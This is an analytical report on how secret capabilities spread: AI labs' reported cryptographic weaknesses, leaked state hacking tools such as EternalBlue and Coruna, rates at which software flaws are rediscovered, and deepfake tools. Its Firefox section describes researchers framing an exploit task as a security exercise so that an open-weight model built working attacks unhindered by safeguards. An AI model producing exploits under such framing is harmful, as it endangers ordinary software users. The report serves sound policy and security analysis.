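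On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, and revealed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting systems in use. It named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Together with two other US agencies, it said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". According to a press report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat.

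Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, was less reassuring. He told organisations to assume the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, a more compact relative of Diffie-Hellman. These methods secure most web traffic and card payments (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which said that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies wrote that the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's papers of 30 November.

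*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had been talking to the government since the summer. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that progress on the mathematics that protects encryption was much faster than expected. The labs have not broken encryption, but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

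Two labs found weaknesses within months of each other, which is some evidence that such discoveries are hard to keep exclusive. The evidence would be stronger if the labs were known to have found the same weaknesses, but neither company nor any press report has said so. If the weaknesses were the same, and both discoveries date from the summer or later, the lag from private discovery to replication was under about six months. If they were different, nobody is yet known to have rediscovered either lab's findings, but there are probably more weaknesses to find. The companies are withholding the exact dates as well as the methods.

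OpenAI and Anthropic are also unusually similar. They train the same kind of model on much of the same published mathematics, and after July everyone knew that a model could do such work. Cocks and Rivest had far less in common when they arrived at nearly the same method. A lab with weaker models might take much longer than either company did, but it now knows that there is something to find, and Prince has suggested where to look.

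### Whether the research stopped

Accounts differ on whether the labs then paused their work on code-breaking. The most definite is a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), in which two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's research nearly stopped in November. The New York Times had already reported pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

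VandeHei, writing for Axios, agrees that the administration asked the labs to pause but adds that it is "unclear if all did". None of the three labs has publicly confirmed pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention a pause in their joint statement, and they say in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities. Anthropic also published its papers on the post-quantum standards in the middle of its reported pause, though it could have finished the research before October. A partial pause, covering attacks on systems in use but not every kind of testing, would fit all these accounts, but no source describes one.

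Besides a pause, the NSA is considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and the agency would see significant code-breaking results first, according to the Reuters sources. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory. They would go well beyond the voluntary review of papers that the NSA arranged with academics around 1980. They would also exclude many of the labs' foreign researchers, some of whom might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the government is right to decide who sees such research.

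### Theft and rediscovery

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The labs are responsible for their own security, and a pause at least limits what a thief could take.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, is among those who oppose a pause. She accepts in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that researchers should be careful about disclosing anything that threatens systems in use, since defenders need time to respond, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she argues against slowing the research itself, because cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attack and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay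 within one country or a handful of labs. Similarly, the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

The case for a pause depends on whether a rival would get the findings much sooner by stealing them than by doing the research. That may well have been true in the 1970s, because so few outsiders were working on the problem, but it is less likely now. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. But the 90-day estimate is for AI models in general, and nobody has published one for code-breaking.

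A pause also harms defenders, which people worried about theft can overlook. Governments and companies are about to rely on the post-quantum standards, and Anthropic's papers of 30 November show that AI can find things in the underlying mathematics that human experts had missed. If there is something worse to find, it would be much better to find it before everyone has moved to those standards.

### Migration dates

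Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They had previously expected to take several more years. That is at most seven months after the joint statement and about a year after the labs began talking to the government. A rival 90 days behind the labs on 5 December would match their capabilities of that date in early March, possibly before either lab had finished the move.

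Most others will take longer to migrate. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029, and an executive order in 2026 moved the US government's deadline from 2035 to 2030. Secrecy would protect the government throughout its migration only if nobody beyond the present holders learned of the weaknesses for more than three years. GCHQ had Cocks's method for about that long before RSA appeared, but at that time there was no risk that someone else's AI model would find it.

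Past migrations have usually taken a long time, as with MD5 at Microsoft. Some equipment also keeps its built-in encryption for its whole working life, so an organisation that buys equipment with the old encryption today may have to replace the machine to change it. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a lab finishes its migration in June 2027, that will not protect messages that somebody recorded in 2026.

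## State hacking tools that reached other hands

Governments keep both hacking programs and methods for breaking ciphers. The programs are easier to lose control of, because someone who obtains one can often just run it, while a rival who hears that a cipher is weak still has to work out why. Outsiders have obtained such programs from leaks, from copies captured while in use, and from sellers.

### Stuxnet and its parts

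Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it. Someone uploaded an early version to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody recognised it. VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, found a later version on 17 June 2010, according to Krebs on Security's *Experts Warn of New Windows Shortcut Flaw* (2010). This version could infect a fully updated Windows 7 computer when the user just looked at the contents of a USB stick.

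*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes the Stuxnet worm's many components. Some, including several zero-day exploits, got the worm into Windows computers and hid it there. Others reprogrammed the small computers that control industrial machinery and hid the changes from the plant's operators.

Criminals wanted the Stuxnet exploit that worked from a USB stick, which used a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files. Microsoft published a warning about the flaw on 16 July 2010. By 20 July the security company ESET was seeing experiments with shortcut files in several ordinary USB worms, according to Virus Bulletin's *Chim Chymine* (2010). Two days later, ESET's *New malicious LNKs here we go* (2010) named two malware families that used the exploit, one of which installed a keystroke logger. ESET called them far less sophisticated than Stuxnet and suspected "bottom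 feeders" of seizing on other people's techniques. On 26 July the security company F-Secure reported that Sality and Zeus, two of the best-known criminal programs of the time, were using the exploit too. Microsoft released a patch on 2 August, but three of the 20 most common malicious programs on Kaspersky's list for that month still used the flaw, as Prince (2010) reported in *Malware Writers Targeted Patched Windows Shortcut Bug in August*.

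The first signs that others were reusing Stuxnet's LNK exploit appeared 33 days after Stuxnet's discovery and four days after Microsoft's warning. F-Secure's *LNK Vulnerability* (Sean, 2010) calls Stuxnet the first malware to use the exploit, but Kaspersky later found it in a worm called Fanny, apparently compiled on 28 July 2008. A criminal program called Zlob also used the flaw in November 2008, though nobody understood at the time what it was doing. At least two groups therefore had the exploit for well over a year before the public heard of it. It is unknown whether Zlob's developers copied the exploit or found the flaw themselves.

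Stuxnet's ability to sabotage industrial equipment took far longer to reappear in other malware. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine, but they did it by operating the controls remotely themselves. The next known malware that gave harmful commands directly to industrial equipment was Industroyer, which blacked out part of Kyiv on 17 December 2016, six and a half years after VirusBlokAda discovered Stuxnet. In 2017 Triton attacked the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and accidentally shut the plant down. The US government has blamed Russian state bodies for both Industroyer and Triton.

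Neither successor is known to have reused Stuxnet's code. Their makers could learn from Stuxnet that such an attack was possible, but had to build their own. Symantec, the security company where the dossier's three authors worked, pointed out that Stuxnet's makers had needed people to set up test systems that mirrored the target. Someone who obtained Stuxnet's files would not get those systems or people with them. Code written to damage particular centrifuges is also of little use against a Ukrainian substation. The shortcut exploit, by contrast, worked on every Windows computer without the patch, and its new users did not need to know anything about Iran.

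Lack of demand probably mattered as well, since a thief can make money more easily from a keystroke logger than from sabotaging a centrifuge. Six and a half years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a determined group would need. But the case shows that a component can spread within weeks while most people who have the files remain unable to repeat the operation it came from.

### EternalBlue

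Security companies use the name Equation Group for hackers they link to the NSA. In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released samples of the Equation Group's tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. It released more over the following months, then published a large cache for anyone to download. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for the European Union's institutions, dates that release to 14 April 2017. The cache included EternalBlue, an exploit that let malware move between Windows computers without any action by their users, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor that let attackers return to a computer afterwards.

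Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned it.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch | Days since the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft's patch | 0 | – |
| 14 April | Shadow Brokers leak | 31 | 0 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 | 74 |

WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom, disrupting British hospitals and many other victims. NotPetya looked like ransomware but gave victims no way to recover their files. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. The attacks caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). An early industry estimate put the damage from WannaCry at $4 billion, and a White House assessment put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion,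 though both figures are rough.

The leak caused only part of that damage. NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their accounting software, and it also spread using stolen passwords, so it could reach computers that had Microsoft's patch. Criminals needed less than 28 days to start using the leaked tools. By 2 May at the latest, 18 days after the leak, they were using EternalBlue and DoublePulsar to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

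Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. A leak can end a lead that long in a day, because it makes the file available to every government and criminal at once, whatever their skill. The lag therefore depends on how well the owner guards its secrets, and it can't be used to judge how hard the tool was to make.

Defenders can at least learn from a public leak what they are facing. The Shadow Brokers released their first samples about seven months before the patch, which alerted the NSA that someone had some of its tools. The patch gave everyone else a month's notice before the leak, and anyone who had installed it was protected from WannaCry's method of spreading. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available free for two months. A longer head start would have helped some organisations, but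 many were still running unpatched machines when NotPetya arrived, more than six weeks after WannaCry made headlines worldwide.

### Buckeye

Other outsiders had Equation Group tools before the Shadow Brokers did. Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in May 2019, describes an espionage group that had used some of them since at least 31 March 2016, 379 days before the Shadow Brokers' leak. The group attacked a target in Hong Kong that day in March and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec does not link the group to a country, but CERT-EU calls Buckeye Chinese.

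Buckeye used its own exploit tool to install a variant of DoublePulsar. The tool relied on two flaws then unknown to Microsoft. Microsoft patched one in March 2017, almost a year after the first known attack, and the other in March 2019, after Symantec had discovered and reported it. As far as anyone knows, Buckeye did not have EternalBlue, but two other exploits in the Shadow Brokers' cache also used the flaw patched in 2017.

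Symantec offers three explanations for how Buckeye got the tools. The best supported is that Buckeye recorded network traffic during an Equation Group attack, perhaps on its own systems, and rebuilt the tools from what it found. Buckeye might instead have broken into a poorly protected Equation Group server, or an Equation Group member might have given it the tools.

Buckeye's DoublePulsar had code for newer versions of Windows than the leaked one, so it probably came from a different source. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, the Equation Group's program for managing its tools, which suggests that Buckeye had only a few of them. This fits a group that captured part of an attack better than one that broke into the place where the tools were kept, which would probably have taken more. But this evidence is indirect, and Symantec's press release was more confident than its research. According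 to Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, the release presented the case as the first the company had seen of attackers recovering unknown tools used against them and using them to attack others.

If that explanation is right, an agency can store an exploit safely but risks giving it away by using it, because the exploit has to be sent to a target's computer and a skilled target may keep a copy. A worm increases the risk because it leaves copies on every machine it infects. A copy of Stuxnet reached an antivirus company, so Microsoft, the public and criminals soon learned about the flaw. After the Equation Group's attack, the copy apparently went to another spying organisation, which had good reason to keep it secret.

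The original owner may then not know that someone else has its tools. Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News it was surprising that Buckeye had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing". An agency deciding whether to tell Microsoft about a flaw has to judge whether anyone else knows of it. An NSA official who assumed that nobody else did would have been wrong about at least one of these flaws from March 2016 until the patch a year later.

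Capturing a tool is harder than downloading a leaked one. Buckeye had to write its own exploit tool, so petty criminals would probably have failed with the same recording. But once someone skilled has done that work, the tools can spread further. Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but attacks with its exploit tool continued until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether the group had kept operating or had passed the tool on.

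### Coruna and the trade in exploits

A government without skilled hackers can buy spyware from commercial surveillance vendors. One example is Pegasus, which takes over a phone and can copy messages or switch on the microphone. The vendors sell such spyware only to states, so in principle it spreads to many governments but to no one else.

Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, spread much further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (3 March 2026) describes 23 exploits for iPhones running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1. Opening a malicious web page on such a phone is enough to infect it.

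| When seen | Who was using Coruna | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor | Selected targets |
| Summer 2025 | Suspected Russian spies | Selected visitors to Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Anyone with a vulnerable iPhone who opened their fake finance websites |

Help Net Security's *Coruna* dates the Ukrainian attacks to July, about five months after the first sighting. The criminals appeared roughly five months after that. These are the dates when Google saw the kit, so each group may have had it earlier, and they may have acquired it in a different order. Criminals were already using Coruna on a large scale when Google published its findings, so widespread use came before the first demonstration.

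The kit was also old when Google found it. On 22 January 2024, 13 months earlier, Apple had fixed the flaw that Google first saw it exploit, and by the end of 2025 Coruna worked only on phones that had missed almost two years of updates. Its origins go back further, to a spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023 on iPhones connected to its own office Wi-Fi and named Operation Triangulation. When Kaspersky later analysed the kit in *Coruna*, it found an updated version of one of that campaign's exploits. The flaws behind the exploit were public by then, so their reappearance alone would be weak evidence of a shared origin, but the code also matched. In its announcement of 26 March 2026, Kaspersky said it was confident that both versions had the same author.

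Nobody has established how the kit changed hands, though Google suspects a market in second-hand exploits. The criminals once mistakenly used a test version that still contained the developers' internal names. Someone who had only recorded an attack would be unlikely to have that version, so a sale or a theft seems more likely. The last stage of the criminals' attack searched for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details, which Google would not have expected from a surveillance vendor's software. Comments in that stage's code suggest that a language model may have helped write it.

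The security company iVerify found that Coruna resembles earlier tools by developers linked to the US government, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026). It may have left American hands through Peter Williams, a former general manager of the defence contractor Trenchant, which made exploits for the US government and selected allies. Williams stole at least eight of Trenchant's exploits between April 2022 and June 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker, according to SecurityWeek's *Ex-US Defense Contractor Executive Jailed for Selling Exploits to Russia*. Uren's *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (2025) identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

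The public evidence linking Coruna to Williams is weaker than the direct tie reported in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026), though that report may be correct. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* does not mention Coruna, and Google says it is unclear how the kit spread. A Russian broker would explain how the suspected Russian spies got the kit, but it is less clear how the surveillance vendor's customer would have got it months earlier.

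The Williams case shows how a sale differs from a leak or a capture. According to the Department of Justice, the contracts with the broker, Operation Zero, provided for further payments in return for continued support, so the buyer was paying for help as well as files. Such help removes much of the protection that owners have when thieves lack the skill to use what they steal. A seller can also sell the same exploits again, and so can each buyer. Secrecy then depends on the least trustworthy person in the chain, and the original owner may not know who that is. Williams was sentenced to 87 months in prison and the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, but neither measure could retrieve the exploits.

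A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, suggests that newer tools also change hands this way. Up-to-date phones were safe from Coruna by the time Google saw it, but DarkSword worked on iOS 18.7, which Apple had released only in September 2025, and some of the flaws it exploited were unknown to Apple when attackers first used them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes attacks in Saudi Arabia in early November 2025, in Turkey later that month and in Ukraine by December. The Turkish attacks involved PARS Defense, a commercial surveillance vendor, and the Ukrainian ones involved the same suspected Russian spies who had used Coruna. At least three groups therefore had a nearly current tool within about two months.

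Both kits have since leaked, and criminals now use them much more widely. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, linked more than 480 web domains between May and November 2026 to one advertising campaign that used exploits from both families and targeted people in over 47 countries. In November iVerify said that criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75 percent of the infections it detected, and spyware such as Pegasus for the rest. It found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by consumers. That rate may not hold for all iPhone owners, because people choose to have their phones scanned, and iVerify sells protection against such attacks. But Smalley also reports that criminals used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices, so ordinary people are almost certainly targets now.

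On 30 November 2026 WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS to update, even if it had not detected an attack on their phone. WhatsApp did not name the malware, but *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (The Hacker News, 2026) names Coruna and DarkSword as the likely reason.

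## How long software flaws stay known to only a few

EternalBlue and Coruna are well known because they spread beyond their original holders, so they can't be used to estimate how long a flaw usually stays secret. Estimating that requires a collection of flaws that includes the ones that stayed secret.

In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, published a study of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a group of professional exploit developers, which RAND called BUSBY to protect its identity. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that some of the group's members had worked for governments and that its exploits attacked Microsoft and Linux systems as well as Mozilla, Google and Adobe products. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource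 for policymakers* (2017) reports that 40 percent of the flaws were still unknown to the public, while Motherboard puts the share at over half.

The flaws became public an average of 6.9 years after they were privately discovered. A quarter became public in less than a year and a half, while another quarter took more than nine and a half years. Building a working exploit took a median of only 22 days, so a few weeks of work could provide years of access.

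Ablon's RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* distinguishes a flaw's longevity from the collision rate, which is the share of flaws that someone else independently finds and discloses in a given period. The report estimates that rate at about 5.7 percent a year and less than 1 percent over 90 days.

### Flaws that two people reported

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got much higher figures from a different kind of record, software makers' logs of reported flaws. Among 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, they counted those that a second person reported before a fix was released.

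| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The first version of the paper gave rediscovery rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. Some of the Chrome duplicates turned out to be two reports from the same person, or from Google's own automated testing. Herr and colleagues also suggested in that version that rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but they removed that section from the revision.

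The two studies found different rates mostly because they sampled different flaws. Bug hunters often run similar tools on the same popular programs, and they report what they find. BUSBY's exploits were valuable only while nobody else knew the flaws, so its members had good reason to prefer obscure ones. The gap appeared very early, with second reports arriving for 6.9 percent of the Chrome flaws within a month, while RAND's rate was still below 1 percent after three months.

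The studies also stop counting at different points. RAND could follow a flaw for years, but duplicate reports largely end when the maker publishes a repair, which for an open-source project may take only a week. Herr and colleagues compare their percentages directly with RAND's yearly rate, but their percentages count only flaws rediscovered before a repair. Chrome's rediscovery rate would have fallen after the first month, because people find the easy flaws first, but nobody can tell from these records how far. If the rate had stayed the same, someone would have rediscovered 58 percent of the flaws within a year.

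Both methods miss a second finder who keeps quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government secrecy mostly worry about foreign agencies secretly finding the same flaws, whereas RAND counted flaws that became public. Software makers' records are incomplete even when finders report a flaw. In 2014 two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL credited only one of them, so Heartbleed is not among the recorded duplicates.

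RAND's sample better matches an intelligence agency's stockpile, though its collision rate is probably too low because it misses people who found the same flaws and didn't disclose them. Herr and colleagues' figures are a better guide to what happens to a flaw that many people are looking for.

### The odds of keeping a secret

If other people find a constant share *r* of secret flaws each year, the chance that nobody else has found a given flaw after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 5.7 percent a year, the chance after three years is 0.943^3, or about 84 percent. The second row of the table uses 15 percent, a round number within the range that Herr and colleagues found.

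| Yearly rediscovery rate | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% |
| 15% | 85.0% | 61.4% | 44.4% |

A flaw has an even chance of staying known to only a few for nearly 12 years at the lower rate, and for a little over four years at the higher rate.

A whole stockpile of flaws is much less likely to stay secret than any one flaw in it. If an agency holds 20 flaws and discoveries are independent, the chance that nobody else finds any of them within a year is 31 percent at the lower rate and 4 percent at the higher one.

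RAND's two main figures are inconsistent under this simple model. If outsiders found 5.7 percent of flaws a year and flaws became public in no other way, flaws would last about 17 years on average. An average of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5 percent become public each year. That rate also fits the finding that a quarter of BUSBY's flaws lasted more than nine and a half years. Some flaws may have become public without anyone rediscovering them, for instance because their finders published them. The owner loses the secret either way, so even on RAND's data the second row is the better guide to how long a flaw stays useful.

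### From patch to attack

Once a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't installed it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tracks the average time from a patch to the first known attack. This average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025, meaning that, on average, the first known attack came before the patch.

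The average is negative when the days by which some attacks came before the patch add up to more than the days by which others came after it. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch, another five days after and a third 14 days after. The average is (−40 + 5 + 14)/3, or −7 days, even though two of the three attacks came after the patch. The median is five days after the patch.

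The average therefore combines how long attackers use a flaw before the software's maker patches it with how quickly they exploit a flaw after a patch is released. In 2023 attackers exploited 97 of Mandiant's 138 flaws as zero-days, before a patch was available, and 41 only afterwards. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers were increasingly favouring zero-days. That shift lowers the average even if attackers get no faster at studying patches, though they were getting faster at that too. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the number stayed below its 2023 level in the next two years.

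All these figures cover only exploited flaws, which are a small minority, so they don't show that a typical flaw is attacked a week before its patch.

Patched flaws seem to be driving the 2026 increase in exploitation. Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). That is about two-thirds more per month. Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly developing exploits for high-risk flaws, and says there was no flood of new zero-days. One of its analysts thinks attackers may be using language models to find what changed between versions of a program.

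The security company Rapid7 also reports short lags for the third quarter. Exploitation began within a week of disclosure in 71 percent of cases (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), and attackers took an average of three days to exploit serious flaws (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Rapid7 saw AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked, but that is probably a minimum because investigators may not be able to tell when an attacker used AI to write an exploit.

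### Six versions of Firefox

Some fixes become public before users can install them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, adds security fixes to its public source code and ships them in a later release. During this interval, called the patch gap, anyone can read the fix, but users' browsers still have the flaw.

Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August 2026, could exploit this gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a set-up meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. The model got a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on that version's release day. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and it then worked without help, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*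 (2026). To succeed, it had to build a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12.

The price is low partly because it excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would need to pay for some of that, though perhaps only once.

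The published fixes were also not enough to attack the most recent versions without a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla repaired that flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, so a later attempt might cost more or fail. The six successes depended on the same flaw, so they are weaker evidence than six independent ones. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed, but they don't think this shows that Chrome is safe from better models.

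Still, the experiment shows that attackers no longer need a closed model for this work. In earlier tests that began with Firefox, Anthropic found that its own closed models, especially Claude Mythos Preview, could build working exploits for patched flaws. The researchers told GLM 5.3 that the task was a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove its safeguards anyway.

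Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public six days before its release and an attacker needs two days to exploit it, users are exposed for four days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would close this gap. It would not protect people who are slow to update, and AI is getting better at recovering a fix from a finished program.

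### Rediscovery by machines

The second Firefox flaw also matters for the older rediscovery rates, because GLM 5.3 rediscovered it in every case, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report. RAND's rate describes people with different skills searching in different places. Copies of one model have the same skills, so if one copy finds a flaw, another may well find it too. Anyone could download GLM 5.3, so the number of people who might find a flaw it could detect depended mainly on how many chose to look.

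AI agents can also find an exploit from a hint. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found one from only a rough idea of what the flaw was about, and could have found it long before the public patch. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that people who discover a flaw now need to conceal that it exists as well as how it works.

Greig reports that monthly disclosures of software flaws also rose, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. If search effort doubled too, and that doubled each secret flaw's chance of being found by someone else, RAND's estimate of 5.7 percent a year would rise to about 11 percent. But disclosures are a poor measure of search effort, because many of the new ones may be minor flaws that nobody looked for before, or flaws in code less than a year old.

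The old rates are therefore probably too low for widely used open-source programs, because anyone can have a model search their code. They may still be about right for obscure equipment whose software few people can obtain. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, is already planning for flaws to stay secret for less time. It will publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has repaired it, and will cut the period to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*).

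Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Google and Mozilla could repeat the count of duplicate reports for 2025 and 2026, noting which reports came from AI and from which model. They would need to compare flaws that had been open for the same length of time, because faster repairs leave less time for duplicates, which could hide a rise in rediscovery. Researchers could also give several different models the same code and see how often they find the same flaws. The flaws would have to be unpublished, because published ones may appear in a model's training data.

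RAND's collection offers another test. Suppose about 80 of BUSBY's flaws were still secret in 2016. If 5.7 percent of the remaining secret flaws became known each year, about 44 would still be secret in 2026; at 15 percent a year, about 16 would be. BUSBY could check how many are still secret, and whether flaws became known faster once AI models began searching for them.

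## Deepfakes of faces, voices and video

Deepfakes are realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings of real people. Making them soon required very little skill, whereas exploiting a known software flaw still takes skill or a model that can do the work. A Reddit user began sharing face-swapped videos in late 2017, and within three months other people were making their own on home computers with a free app.

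### How a face swap works

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) explains that the original program has one encoder, which reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers, and two decoders, which turn such a list back into a picture. To put Ann's face on Bob in a video, someone first collects a few hundred pictures of each. During training, the encoder compresses pictures of both people, while one decoder learns to rebuild Ann's face and the other Bob's. Because both decoders work from the same kind of list, the encoder comes to record mostly what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as expressions, head angles and lighting, and each decoder supplies the features of its own person.

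To make the swap, the program runs each frame of Bob through the encoder and then through Ann's decoder, which produces Ann's face with Bob's expression.

This was a small job by the standards of AI research. In the version that *MesoNet* (2018) describes, each face measured 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values, which the encoder reduced to 1,024 numbers. The model had to learn only two faces, the pictures needed no labels, and the graphics card in a gaming PC could handle the arithmetic. How-to guides of the time estimated about half a day per video, according to FactorDaily's *Desi Deepfakes are already a thing. Brace yourself for AI-powered disinfo*. Better versions took several days to train on high-end cards, according to *OGAN* (2020). Users had to retrain the model for each new pair of people. They needed many pictures of both, so actresses were the easiest targets at first.

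### From the laboratory to FakeApp

University researchers had already shown more sophisticated systems. Face2Face (2016) copied an actor's expressions onto a person in an existing video in real time. *Synthesizing Obama* (2017) used many hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses as training data and generated mouth movements to match recordings of his voice. Neither team released a tool that the public could download.

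The Reddit user "deepfakes" made videos that replaced one person's face with another's. This did not reproduce either system, since both changed what a person seemed to say or express. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a study by the detection company Deeptrace, dates the user's forum to 2 November 2017. The forum's purpose was to put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Most people first heard of it from *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017), published on 11 December.

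The code was public on GitHub by the end of that month. FakeApp, which let people use the method without programming, followed in mid-January 2018 according to VICE, or late January according to FactorDaily. On 26 January, Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) reported that people were using an app to make fake pornography of women they knew. The code was therefore openly released at most two months after the first demonstration, and an app that amateurs could use was released less than three months after it.

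Measured from Face2Face, the lag is nearly two years, but the capability was different. A closer comparison is BuzzFeed's April 2018 video, which used FakeApp to put the director Jordan Peele's mouth on old footage of Obama (Resnick, 2018, *Deepfakes and Fake Media are Coming for our Memories*). Many viewers would have seen little difference between this video and the laboratory's work of the previous summer, but Peele had to perform the speech himself, while the laboratory system needed only the audio.

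Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, 97 days after it opened. It had over 90,000 subscribers by then, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Many of them moved to a new site, MrDeepfakes, which opened about a week after the ban and became the largest of its kind. DeepFaceLab, a popular open-source face-swapping program, sent its users there for technical help.

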